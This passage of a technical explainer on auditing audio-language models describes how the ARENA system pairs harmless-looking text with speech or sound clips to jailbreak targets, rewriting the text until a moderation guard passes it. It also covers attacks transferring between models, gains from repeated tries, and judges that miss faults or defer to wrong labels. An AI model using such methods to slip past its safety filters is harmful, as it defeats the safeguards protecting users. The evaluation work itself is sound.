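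A model may also register an attribute that nobody has asked about. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) played recordings to Google's open model Gemma-4-12B without any question or instruction. Simple classifiers recovered the speaker's gender from the final layer with a score of 0.998 out of 1. Classifiers at layer 6 also identified individual speakers from a known group with 99.7% accuracy, but those at the final layer did little better than chance. Rahul and colleagues caution that a model does not necessarily use information that a classifier can recover.

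Most people can tell a speaker's gender from a recording, so finding that information inside a model that has just received the recording does not prove discrimination. Identical answers to a man and a woman also do not prove that the model never distinguished them, because the distinction may affect answers to questions the auditor did not ask. Casper and colleagues point out that the evidence against such a distinction would be stronger if a classifier could not recover the attribute from the model's internal representations.

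### The bare model and the product

A test of the bare model shows how the model behaves on its own. This matters to a business that will build its own product on the model, and to anyone who wants to know what happens when a filter fails. A test of the product shows what a user will encounter with the planned system prompt, filters and audio processing in place. Aloufi and colleagues used published weights and mention no added filters, so their figures describe bare models and do not give the rate for any voice assistant built on them.

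A simplified calculation shows why the two results can differ so much. Let $d$ be the share of unsafe requests that the bare model declines, and $f$ the share of its remaining answers that an output filter replaces. The refusal rate that the auditor observes is

$$R = d + (1-d)f.$$

Suppose one model declines 90% of unsafe requests and has no filter, while another declines only 20% but has a filter that catches 87.5% of the rest. Both products refuse 90% of unsafe requests. If a customer then builds on each model without the filter, the first will answer 10% of unsafe requests and the second 80%. The auditor cannot recover the model's refusal rate $d$ and the filter's catch rate $f$ from the overall refusal rate $R$, because black-box access does not allow the filter to be studied separately from the rest of the system.

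Safeguards can also create faults. A bare model might tell the child to switch off the power and fetch an adult because of the risk of electrocution. An output filter that reacts to the word "electrocution" could delete this warning and leave only an apology. The product would then fail the auditor's test even though the bare model would pass it. If the auditor had tested only the product, the developer might waste time retraining a model that had answered well.

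An audit report should state whether the auditor tested the bare model or the product. If the developer will not say which safeguards were on, the report should describe the target as a model with unknown safeguards and not attribute refusals to the model itself.

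## How does a complete black-box audio audit work?

ARENA, the automated red-teaming system that He and colleagues built, covers every step of a test, from a written objective to a final count of faults. For each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list, it searches for a harmless-looking text and a recording that together get the target model to comply.

### One objective from start to finish

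Five auxiliary models do the work around the target, and one of them has two jobs.

| Job | Model | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, which writes and revises the test case | Qwen3-32B, an open language model with further training | The objective and, after a failed attempt, the last case, the target's answer and feedback |
| Guard, which screens the text | Llama Guard 3, a moderation model | The text alone |
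| Speech synthesizer | Piper | The words to speak |
| Sound synthesizer | TangoFlux | A description of a sound |
| Search judge | MD-Judge, a model for rating the safety of answers | The record of each attempt |
| Final judge | Llama Guard 3, in a separate call | The objective, the text, the intended audio in words, what the target said it heard, and its answer |

As a harmless example, a developer might forbid its model to explain how to change a light bulb. The controller writes a text prompt that asks for help without mentioning a bulb. It also chooses between speech and environmental sound, and writes the words or sound description for the audio, which supplies the missing subject. If the guard labels the text prompt unsafe, the attempt ends before ARENA makes any audio. Otherwise, Piper converts the words to speech, or TangoFlux turns the description into a four-second sound.

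ARENA sends the recording to the target twice. The first time, it prompts the target only to identify what is in the recording, which is the recognition check. The second time, it sends the same recording with the controller's text and saves the answer.

MD-Judge then reports what went wrong, if anything did. The target may have refused, misheard, described the recording instead of answering, or given advice too vague to use. The controller revises the case in response, changing the text, the audio, or both, but keeping the objective the same. After a mishearing, for example, it might choose a simpler sound or switch to speech.

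The loop stops when MD-Judge's score reaches a set threshold, or after 30 revisions. ARENA then freezes the highest-scoring attempt. Llama Guard 3 labels that attempt once, and the controller never receives the label.

The audit uses a second judge because a search exploits the first judge's mistakes. If the first judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers (an invented figure), it would flag at least one of 31 safe answers about 47% of the time, and a search that stopped at the first flag would report a fault. The second judge has only one chance per objective to make such a mistake. Adding it helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes.

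### How the controller learned to write tests

He et al. prepared 2,000 training cases that don't overlap with AdvBench. Speech carries the risky context in 1,200 of them, and an environmental sound carries it in the other 800. They ran each case once, without revision, and used MD-Judge's reports to score it between −1 and 1. A harmful answer scored higher if it was specific and drew on the audio. A bare refusal scored −0.13, and a case whose text failed the guard scored −1.

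The researchers used these scores to train Qwen3-32B in two stages. They first trained it to reproduce the cases with positive scores, giving more weight to the better ones. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of examples to favour the better one. They dropped pairs dominated by the target's mishearing, since these reveal little about how well the controller had written the case.

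The controller was frozen before the test on AdvBench, so during the search it adapts only by reading feedback and carries nothing over from one objective to the next. The paper does not say which target answered the 2,000 training cases. If the controller was trained on one of the four targets, it might do better against that one, and readers cannot check for this.

### What counts as a fault

A fault must meet two conditions. The guard must classify the text alone as safe, and the final judge must determine that the target correctly recognized the audio and gave an unsafe, usable answer based on it. The first condition excludes requests that a text-only filter could have stopped. The second excludes harmless answers and answers unrelated to the recording.

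The fault detection rate (FDR) is the share of all objectives that meet both conditions:

$$\text{FDR} = \text{text-pass rate} \times \text{conditional success rate}.$$

The text-pass rate is the share of objectives whose final text passed the guard. The conditional success rate is the share of those objectives that also produced a fault. For GPT-Audio, the commercial target, the two rates were 98.5% and 76.5%, so about 75.4% of all objectives ($0.985 \times 0.765$) both passed the guard and produced a fault. About 512 of the 520 texts passed, and 392 of those produced a fault.

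That leaves 128 objectives (24.6%) without a fault. In about eight, the text failed the guard. In the other 120, the target may have refused, misheard the recording or answered too vaguely. He et al. describe all three patterns but do not count them. The 24.6% does not measure how often the target behaved safely, because it also includes cases in which the target never understood the test.

The high text-pass rate might be lower with another guard. Llama Guard 3 screens the text both during the search and in the final count, so the controller can keep rewriting until the same guard accepts it. A rate near 100% therefore shows that the controller learned to satisfy this guard.

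### ARENA against two fixed test sets

He and colleagues compared ARENA with two collections of ready-made audio tests. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) introduced the first, AJailBench, a dataset of adversarial audio prompts with a toolkit for varying them. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the second by collecting 246 harmful requests from four existing benchmarks, recording them in various synthetic voices and applying eight attack methods. This produced more than 245,000 recordings.

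| Target | ARENA, FDR | AJailBench, FDR | JALMBench, FDR | ARENA, average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 87.9% | 31.2% | 12.6% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 71.5% | 10.8% | 11.9% | 9.1 |
| MiMo-Audio | 68.1% | 25.3% | 10.7% | 12.5 |
| GPT-Audio | 75.4% | 24.6% | 11.3% | 11.4 |

ARENA found far more faults than JALMBench on every target, but the comparison favors it. JALMBench never required its texts to look harmless, and the guard accepted only 25.3% of them, so JALMBench could not have scored above 25.3% even if the target had failed every test. Dividing JALMBench's score by its text-pass rate gives a conditional success rate of about 45% on GPT-Audio, compared with ARENA's 76.5%. ARENA still has a clear lead, but a much smaller one than in the table.

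JALMBench and ARENA may not have used the same requests, either. JALMBench includes only 50 AdvBench requests, from a deduplicated list, and He and colleagues do not explain how they matched its material to their 520 objectives. ARENA's search finds more faults, but its tests are less varied. On He and colleagues' own measure of variety, which they do not define, ARENA scored between 31.8% and 34.2%, and JALMBench scored 58.6%.

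A study of text models gives better evidence that adapting tests to a model's answers helps. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, starting from one collection of cases that were either sent unchanged or used by a model to develop new tests as results came in. Adaptive testing produced a higher failure rate for every model that had a baseline. The gap was widest for models using tools, on which the unchanged cases found almost no failures.

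The size of the gain depended heavily on the test writer. Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried all 49 pairings of seven test writers with seven judges. Measured failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, and the choice of writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation. ARENA's figures for the same four targets might have been very different with another controller.

CART also tests more heavily where it has already found failures, so its failure rate partly reflects where it searched most. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this rate as the frequency of failures in real use. The same warning applies to ARENA, although its rate is easier to interpret because each of the 520 objectives gets the same maximum number of attempts and counts once. GPT-Audio's FDR of 75.4% means that ARENA found a successful attack for about three in four objectives, not that three in four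 users, or even attackers, would get harmful answers.

### How much comes from trying again?

On its first attempt, ARENA succeeded for 23% to 30% of objectives across the three open models. After up to 30 revisions, its success rate was 88% on Audio Flamingo 3, 74% on Qwen2-Audio and 68% on MiMo-Audio. Most of the gain came in the first ten rounds. These rates are conditional, so they are not exactly comparable with the FDRs of the fixed sets, but ARENA's first-attempt rates were in roughly the same range as AJailBench's.

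Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why such comparisons can mislead. In one published result they discuss, one attack on a text model scored 89% and another 31%. The first got 392 responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the second got one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is weak evidence that the first attack is better.

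Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 undisguised requests, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 elaborate attacks scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

He et al. argue that their controller uses the feedback and does not merely produce more attempts. They may well be right, but they report no test that distinguishes the two. Such a test would have the controller write 31 new cases for each objective without seeing any answers. If it found nearly as many faults this way, an auditor could drop the feedback loop and run all the attempts in parallel.

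In tests by He and colleagues, attacks succeeded less often as the target model's temperature rose, but replaying fixed attacks measures only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues found that on Llama 2 models, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% at most temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which adds up over many tries. An auditor who sees fewer successful attacks at a higher temperature should therefore repeat the queries before calling that setting safer.

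The ARENA paper gives the controller's temperature in the main test as 0.7 but describes the target's temperature only as moderate, so anyone repeating the audit would have to guess the target's exact value.

### Sixteen renderings of one sound

Success on MiMo-Audio rose from 49% with one rendering of each sound to 85% with sixteen, which also shows how much the cases differ.

If every case had the same 49% chance on each rendering and the draws were independent, the chance of at least one success in 16 would be

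$$1-(1-0.49)^{16} \approx 0.99998.$$

If the cases were equally difficult, practically all of them would have succeeded, but 15% did not, so they must differ in difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same thing in attacks on several commercial models. The chance of success on each request rose as quickly as the formula predicts, but the average across requests rose more slowly because some had extremely low chances.

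The simplest explanation for MiMo-Audio's results would be that some cases never succeed and the rest succeed on some renderings but not others. If 15% of cases never succeeded and each of the other 85% had a 58% chance of succeeding per rendering, the success rate would be 49% with one rendering and 85% with sixteen.

A smoother spread of difficulty fits equally well. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the chances of success across cases with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of cases still unsuccessful after $N$ draws is then

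$$\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Setting $\alpha \approx 0.48$ and $\beta \approx 0.50$ reproduces both of MiMo-Audio's figures. On this curve, about 15% of cases have less than a 5% chance per rendering, and about 14% have more than a 95% chance.

A test with 64 renderings could help distinguish the two explanations. Success would stay at 85% if the remaining cases were impossible, but would reach about 92% on the Beta curve. Two measurements are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so an auditor who stops at 16 renderings should report the remaining 15% as cases where all 16 attempts failed, not as cases the model handles safely.

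The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. With one rendering, Audio Flamingo 3 failed more often than Qwen2-Audio (70% vs. 59%). With sixteen, Qwen2-Audio failed about as often or slightly more often (96% vs. 95%). Feng and colleagues report a clearer reversal on the text model GPT-4.1-mini, where an attack that was weaker than another on one attempt was stronger by the fifteenth.

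### Faults that carry over to other models

He and colleagues also took the cases that succeeded against one target and replayed them unchanged on the others. The diagonal shows ARENA's conditional success rate when it searched on the target itself.

| Tested on | Cases found on Audio Flamingo 3 | Cases found on Qwen2-Audio | Cases found on MiMo-Audio | Cases found on GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
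| Audio Flamingo 3 | 87.9% | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 59.7% | 74.2% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| MiMo-Audio | 60.0% | 37.1% | 68.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-Audio | 50.4% | 41.0% | 52.2% | 76.5% |

Between 37% and 68% of the cases worked on a model they had not been written for. Cases found on MiMo-Audio often worked on Qwen2-Audio, but the reverse was much less common. Shared weaknesses help an auditor with few queries, who can search for them on an open model first.

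The diagonal and off-diagonal cells appear to have different denominators. The diagonal counts successes among all objectives whose text passed the guard, while the off-diagonal replays seem to include only cases that had already succeeded on another model. If so, the 50.4% of Audio Flamingo 3's roughly 457 successful cases that also succeeded on GPT-Audio would be about 230 faults, or 44% of the 520 objectives. ARENA's own search on GPT-Audio reached 75.4%, so replaying old cases would have found more than half as many faults as a new search, with far fewer queries.

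### What the search costs

The average for GPT-Audio was 11.4 attempts per objective. Each attempt normally takes two queries, one for the recognition check and one for the request itself, so a full run needs roughly

$$520 \times 11.4 \times 2 = 11{,}856$$

queries to the target. That is about 30 for each of the 392 faults. Replaying the cases from Audio Flamingo 3 would take about four queries per fault, not counting the search that found them. For all four targets together, the same calculation gives about 43,900 queries.

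The estimate assumes that the average covers all 520 objectives and includes the first attempt, that every text passed the guard, and that ARENA made one rendering per attempt. If the average of 11.4 counts only revisions, the total for GPT-Audio rises to about 12,900. If the average covers only successful searches and the other 128 searches each used 30 attempts, the total is about 16,600. If the guard rejected any texts, the total would be lower, because those texts never reached the target.

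The reported average of 9.1 attempts for Qwen2-Audio gives some reason for doubt. About 148 of the model's objectives ended without a confirmed fault. At 30 attempts each, these would account for 8.5 of the 9.1, leaving less than one attempt for each success. Either the average leaves out failed searches, or many searches stopped early because MD-Judge flagged cases that Llama Guard 3 later rejected.

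The nearly 6,000 attempts on GPT-Audio also require a similar number of calls to the controller, the guard and MD-Judge, plus the audio synthesis. The 2,000 training cases add up to 4,000 more queries to some target. The attempts on one objective have to run in sequence, but the 520 searches are independent and can run in parallel.

### Limits of the design

AdvBench lists harms that people had already thought of, and because it is public, developers can train their models to refuse its requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two such benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark requests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much AdvBench's requests differ from those of real attackers.

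Similar requests also make the sample less informative than its size suggests. Treating the 520 objectives as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points around GPT-Audio's 75.4%. Kaur gives the example of families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. If the objectives were grouped that way, the margin would grow to about 5.1 points. The thousands of attempts do not shrink the margin because, Kaur argues, a series of attempts in which each builds on the last counts as one trial. ARENA therefore has at most 520 trials per target.

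The test uses only synthetic audio, and Piper's voices and TangoFlux's four-second clips don't cover telephone audio, overlapping speech or long conversations. The controller specifies the words or the sound but can't separately set the speaker's age or tone, so ARENA is poorly suited to finding the fault where a model answers a child asking about a light bulb as if the child were an adult.

The final judge scores from text alone, and its only information about the recording is the intended description and the target's own account. If the two disagree, TangoFlux may have generated the wrong sound or the target may have misidentified the right one. *AUTEUR* (2026), which describes a red-teaming system for models that generate sound from text, scores the waveform itself. A similar check in ARENA could reject bad recordings before they reach the target. He and colleagues also report no run with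 the text alone or with an unrelated recording. Such runs would show directly whether an unsafe answer depended on the sound.

The range of targets is also narrow. The three open models are small, and the researchers mention no added filters. GPT-Audio had whatever safeguards OpenAI used at the time, and the researchers do not say which version they tested. An auditor of a newer commercial voice model could reuse the method but would have to measure that model's failure rate separately.

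## Which auxiliary models may be used, and how far can they be trusted?

Black-box access limits what an auditor can learn about the target, but not which other models the auditor may use or how much the auditor may know about them. For instance, He and colleagues trained ARENA's controller themselves. Their threat model allows auxiliary models to generate tests, moderate them, label rewards and build the preference pairs for training the controller. It does not list transcription or giving the final verdict, but both tasks need only outputs that the auditor already has.

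An auxiliary model breaks the black-box rule only when it brings in hidden information about the target.

| Role | What would break black-box access | Error the role can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | The writer has read the target's hidden system prompt | Some kinds of fault never get a test |
| Synthesizing speech | The auditor tunes the voice with the target's gradients | The voice lacks the intended age or emotion, or sounds artificial enough to change the answer |
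| Synthesizing other sounds | The auditor tunes the sound with the target's gradients | The clip does not contain the sound described |
| Transcribing spoken outputs | The words come from the developer's internal logs | A wrong word hides a fault, and tone disappears |
| Moderating test text | The verdicts come from the developer's hidden filters | Useful tests drop out, or openly harmful text gets through |
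| Labelling rewards | The scores use the target's output probabilities | The controller learns to write cases that the labeller wrongly rewards |
| Final verdict | The judge sees the target's internal signals | False alarms and missed faults go straight into the reported rate |

The errors differ greatly in size. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) measured the effect of synthetic speech by re-recording single turns of 100 harmless dialogues with the words unchanged. Judge models then rated the dialogues only 0.014 to 0.031 points safer on a scale from 0 to 1.

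Transcription did more damage, even though the speech recogniser Whisper got only about 2% to 5% of the words wrong in unsafe turns, depending on its size. When a text-only judge, Llama 3.1 8B, read Whisper's transcripts instead of correct ones, the gap between its average scores for safe and unsafe dialogues fell from 0.457 to less than 0.29 at the severity level where the gap was narrowest. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that all the evidence of harm is often in a few words, so a single mistake can remove it. An auditor who transcribes spoken answers before judging them should therefore have people listen to a sample.

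A model that screens the test audio can be wrong too. Miller and colleagues generated several versions of important utterances and used the emotion classifier emotion2vec, along with pitch and speaking rate, to decide which to keep. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, found that a version of this classifier named the emotion correctly in 80% of 240 acted clips. An auditor who relied on it alone might discard good recordings and keep some that sound wrong to people.

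### Permission in practice

A threat model is a technical statement and does not grant legal permission. The auditor also has to meet the requirements of the companies that provide the auxiliary models, the people whose voices appear in the tests, and the target model's developer.

Safety tests often need content that a provider would not want its model to produce. Ivry and Watanabe had GPT-4o write dialogue turns containing harms such as hate, violence and deception, but that does not mean a provider will allow other auditors to do the same. An auditor who uses one company's model to write tests, another's to speak them and a third's to judge the answers needs permission from all three companies. Terms can change during a project, so the auditor should keep dated copies of them and get any exception in writing.

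Restrictions on a voice service can also bias the results. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) describe more than 10,000 test clips, some in cloned voices. They kept an unsafe clip only if it met the basic constraints of the speech and cloning tools and sounded natural. Their set therefore leaves out any clips those tools refused to make, even though an attacker with an unrestricted tool could make them. If a provider blocks a category of test, the auditor should report that category as untested.

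The safest voice to use for harmful test audio is one whose owner has agreed to this kind of content, including its storage and any publication. Kang and colleagues collected voice samples of public figures, cloned the voices and made them speak lines that broke platforms' safety policies. In describing this method, they do not mention asking the people concerned. Ivry and Watanabe worked with synthetic dialogues, which reduces the privacy risk, but the original synthesizer had used recordings of actors as reference voices. An actor who agreed to record emotional sentences for research has not necessarily agreed to supply the voice for a threat. Some material, such as sexual content in a child's voice, may be illegal to create even with a fully synthetic voice.

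Confidentiality depends on where each auxiliary model runs. Three of ARENA's auxiliary models read the target's answers: the controller, the search judge and the final judge. If one of them runs on another company's servers, that company receives the outputs of an unreleased model and may keep them. The developer might not allow this, especially if the company is a competitor. An auditor can avoid this by running every auxiliary model locally, which is possible with the models He and colleagues chose. A local judge may be weaker, though, since the open audio models that Kang and colleagues tested were less accurate than the commercial ones.

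### Why the search needs a different judge

ARENA has a separate final judge because false alarms build up over a search. If a search judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers (a hypothetical rate) and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 harmless answers is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{16} \approx 0.28.$$

The mistakes may not be independent. If the judge always wrongly flags the same phrase, the mistakes will cluster in a few cases, and fewer than 28% of cases will have a false alarm.

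If the final judge also has a 2% false-alarm rate and its mistakes are independent of the search judge's, both will wrongly flag only about 0.6% of harmless cases. If it repeats half of the search judge's false alarms, that figure rises to about 14%. Two judges trained on similar data could easily share mistakes, so the fact that the models have different names is weak evidence of independence.

A search can also adapt to a judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of text judges, warns that an attack's reported success may rise only because the attack exploits the judge's false positives. The risk is greater in ARENA because the controller could adapt to MD-Judge's errors both in training and during the search. MD-Judge's own count of faults would therefore have been hard to trust.

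ARENA may not separate its judges as fully as it appears to. Its formula for weighting the training cases gives a bonus to each detected fault, as defined by the verdict of Llama Guard 3, the final judge. Elsewhere, He and colleagues write that MD-Judge supplied the training labels and that they kept the final judge's labels out of training. The formula may just be loosely written, but if it is accurate, the controller learned something about the final judge's verdicts before the test.

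The experiment with 16 renderings of each sound raises a similar doubt, because He and colleagues do not say which judge ended the tries by labeling a response unsafe. If it was Llama Guard 3, its false alarms could build up over the 16 tries. Assuming independent mistakes, a false-alarm rate of 2% could account for at most about 13 points of the 36-point rise on MiMo-Audio, but a rate of about 8% could account for all of it. Nobody can rule this out without knowing how often Llama Guard 3 is wrong on these answers.

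### What ARENA's final judge never hears

ARENA's final judge never receives the waveform, so it can only compare the intended description with the target's report of what it heard. This catches obvious mishearings. For example, if the description is "glass breaking" and the target reports applause, the case does not count as a fault.

The final judge misses anything about the sound that isn't mentioned in the text it reads. Suppose the intended speech is "How do I change this light bulb?" and the target repeats the words correctly, then gives full instructions. The judge receives a harmless question and a helpful answer, and can't detect whether the synthesizer used a child's voice. It would also miss an unplanned second voice in the background, or a mocking tone that contradicts the words of a spoken reply.

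The comparison of descriptions can also be too strict. A target might call an explosion "a loud industrial noise" and still use what it heard to give a dangerous answer. A strict judge would reject the match, and the audit would miss a real fault. Llama Guard 3 normally labels content safe or unsafe, but here it must also decide whether two descriptions match and whether advice is specific enough to use.

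He et al. inspected some of the logs by hand to describe why attempts failed. They do not report comparing the judge's final labels with human labels, so its error rate is unknown. Such a comparison would probably be useful, because when a member of Aloufi et al.'s team checked a judge of spoken requests, the person and the judge agreed on the safety level of only 68% of the answers.

### A guard that listens

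AudioGuard, from Kang and colleagues, uses a specialised detector for the waveform and a text model for the words. For ARENA, He and colleagues wrote 2,000 training cases, drawing on AudioGuard's list of audio risks.

The first part, SoundGuard, scores a recording for cues such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or gunfire. It adds a small classifier to an existing network for recognising speakers. The second part, ContentGuard, transcribes the recording with Whisper, then uses a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 to score the transcript for harms such as fraud and harassment. The two parts can run at the same time.

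Written rules then combine the scores. Rule $r$ applies when

$$\left(\bigwedge_{k \in S_r} s_k \ge \tau_k\right) \wedge \left(\bigwedge_{\ell \in C_r} c_\ell \ge \tau_\ell\right),$$

where $s_k$ is the score for a sound cue, $c_\ell$ the score for a type of content and each $\tau$ a threshold. The sign $\wedge$ means "and", so every score named in the rule must reach its threshold. A rule might block a clip that combines a public figure's voice with misinformation, although either one alone would be acceptable. Developers can change the rules without retraining the detectors, and a reviewer can see which scores triggered a decision.

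Kang and colleagues built AudioSafetyBench to test the system. They collected the safety policies of more than 20 audio platforms, turned them into a list of risks, and made clips in 17 languages with more than 50 speakers. The set includes harmless clips that might cause false alarms, such as sirens in a film. For speech, the guard's answer counted as correct only if it got both the sound risk and the content risk right.

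The table gives accuracy in percent on the three parts of AudioSafetyBench, then the average over four benchmarks from other researchers. The third part consists of cases made with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service.

| Guard or judge | Speech | Other sounds | ElevenLabs cases | Outside benchmarks | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 1.42 |
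| Gemini 3 | 35.7 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 3.25 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9 | 72.0 | 40.0 | 82.3 | 2.54 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5 | 60.7 | 36.2 | 70.3 | 1.83 |
| Gemma 3n | 19.4 | 37.9 | 42.7 | 66.7 | 0.82 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.5 | 59.7 | 10.3 | 64.0 | 1.04 |

AudioGuard outperforms Gemini 3 by 47.5 points on Kang and colleagues' own speech clips, but by only about 4 points on the outside benchmarks. Part of the larger gap is probably due to training, since they trained AudioGuard on their own risk categories, while the other models had to apply them from a prompt. The smaller gap is the better guide to how AudioGuard would perform on an unfamiliar audit, although some of the outside benchmarks only required a choice between safe and unsafe.

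The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. On the ElevenLabs cases, AudioGuard scored 89.0% for getting both risks right, but SoundGuard scored only 79.0% for the sound risk alone. A guard cannot get both right more often than it gets one of them right. The paper also reports two different scores for the other sounds, 87.6% and 81.5%, although only the sound label should affect the result there. The scoring or the clips may have differed, but Kang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancies, and the exact percentages deserve caution until they do.

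The speeds are not strictly comparable either, because Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own graphics card but timed Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet. The difference in speed may still matter to an auditor who must wait for the service and pay for it, but it does not show that AudioGuard needs less computation.

An auditor could use SoundGuard to check that a test clip contains the intended sound before sending it to the target. AudioGuard is less suited to the light-bulb fault, because it labels recordings and the fault depends on whether the answer suits the person who asked. The auditor could use SoundGuard to analyze the question and a text judge to assess the answer, but would have to test that combination separately.

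### Can an audio-language model judge another one?

Giving the final judge the waveform seems an obvious remedy for ARENA's gap. Ivry and Watanabe tested how well audio-language models judge dialogues from audio. They had GPT-4o make 24,000 unsafe variants of 100 safe synthetic dialogues, each three to ten turns long. Each variant replaces a single turn with an unsafe one, in one of eight categories and at one of five levels of severity.

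Five people rated a sample of 160 dialogues. On average they recognised 97.2% of the unsafe ones, but marked 15.3% of the safe ones as unsafe. They recognised 90% of the mildest unsafe cases, so the labels for those are less certain.

Six audio-language models and text-only Llama scored the dialogues from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe. The study defines "sensitivity" as the smallest average drop in score that unsafe content caused at any severity level, rather than the usual share of unsafe dialogues that a judge catches.

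In the main comparison, Llama with correct transcripts had the largest drop, 0.457. The best results for the three audio judges were 0.280 for Audio Flamingo 3, 0.231 for Qwen2-Audio and about 0.23 for MERaLiON. Adding audio to the transcript helped some judges and hurt others. Llama was also among the least stable, because its drop depended heavily on where in the dialogue the unsafe turn came. Changing the prompt could shift a judge's sensitivity by as much as 0.4, nearly as much as Llama's drop.

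No judge was best in every respect. A second comparison, which added three newer judges, gave much lower figures for some of the original ones. Audio Flamingo 3's figure with both audio and transcript fell from 0.280 to 0.048. An auditor should therefore test the exact judge, prompt and input the audit will use. Ivry and Watanabe also point out that their dialogues were synthetic, in English and limited to one unsafe turn each, so performance on real conversations could differ.

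Miller and colleagues tested whether a judge can tell which answer suits the way someone spoke, a narrower question that is closer to the light-bulb case. They recorded 189 sentences in two contrasting emotions each, with a suitable reply for each version. In the ordinary test, the judge received one recording and chose between the two replies. In the easier test, it received both recordings and matched them to the replies. A second task used longer conversations in which the words stayed the same but the user became frustrated at a different point, so the right reply depended on when the frustration began.

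The table shows accuracy in percent when the judge was prompted to attend to emotion, or to the moment the emotion changed. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Emotion, one recording | Emotion, both recordings | Timing, one recording | Timing, both recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
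| Voxtral-Small-24B | 53.2 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 47.2 |

People did much better on the timing task, scoring between 88% and 92%. On the emotion task they ranged from 62% to 100%, so some of those recordings may have been ambiguous. Real speech gave similar patterns of success and failure, so the synthetic voices probably did not cause the judges' poor results.

To help locate the failures, one further question asked the judge to name the emotion, and another stated the emotion in text and asked for the right reply. Gemini-3-Pro still failed the ordinary test on 26% of the items for which it had answered both questions correctly. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion.

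In a controlled test, the auditor chooses the voice, so they can tell a text judge that the speaker is a child and ask only whether the answer was suitable. The judge then does not have to infer the speaker's age from the audio, which is the hardest part of the task, but a wrong label would mislead it. People who do not know the intended label should first confirm that the recording sounds like a child.

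Park and colleagues show that a supplied label can override the sound. They gave six audio judges a recording of an emotional voice together with a written summary that named the wrong emotion. Accuracy fell to 10% or less for five of them. The sixth, Audio Flamingo 3, fell from 68% with audio alone to 38%. In another test, the prompt included a wrong reference answer, which GPT-Audio repeated in 45% to 99% of cases, depending on where the answer appeared in the prompt.

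Judges seldom accepted a wrong label for the language someone was speaking. Park and colleagues conclude that a judge tends to reject a false label when the right answer is audible. But the study's written summaries included a transcript, from which most judges could identify the language without the audio. The test with a reference answer gives cleaner evidence because it had no transcript. In that test, five of the six judges followed the wrong language no more often than chance.

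For ARENA, an audio judge might not help if it also receives the intended description, because it could repeat the description instead of checking the clip. The auditor should first ask the judge to describe the clip without seeing the intended description, then compare the two descriptions.

A judge model asked to compare two recordings may choose by their order rather than their sound. Park and colleagues presented pairs of clips in both orders and counted how often a judge chose the same position both times. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking always did, which means its choice never depended on the sound. Gemini-3-Flash identified the matching speaker in 88% of trials when the researchers joined the clips into one recording. When they sent the same clips as separate files, it always chose the same position and scored 50%. An auditor who compares a child's recording with an adult's should test both orders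 and discard a judge that keeps choosing the same position.

### Correcting a fault rate for judge error

If an auditor knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the reported rate. Here sensitivity has its usual meaning, the share of real faults that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Call them $q_1$ and $q_0$. If $\theta$ is the true fault rate, the judge will flag a share

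$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

The first term counts real faults and the second counts false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to language-model judges. In a hypothetical audit, the judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity and flags 10% of answers. The corrected rate is

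$$\frac{0.10+0.95-1}{0.95+0.80-1}=\frac{0.05}{0.75}\approx 6.7\%.$$

About 67 of 1,000 answers would be real faults, and the judge would catch 53 of them. It would also flag 47 of the 933 harmless answers, so nearly half of its 100 reported faults would be false alarms, even though it passes 95% of harmless answers.

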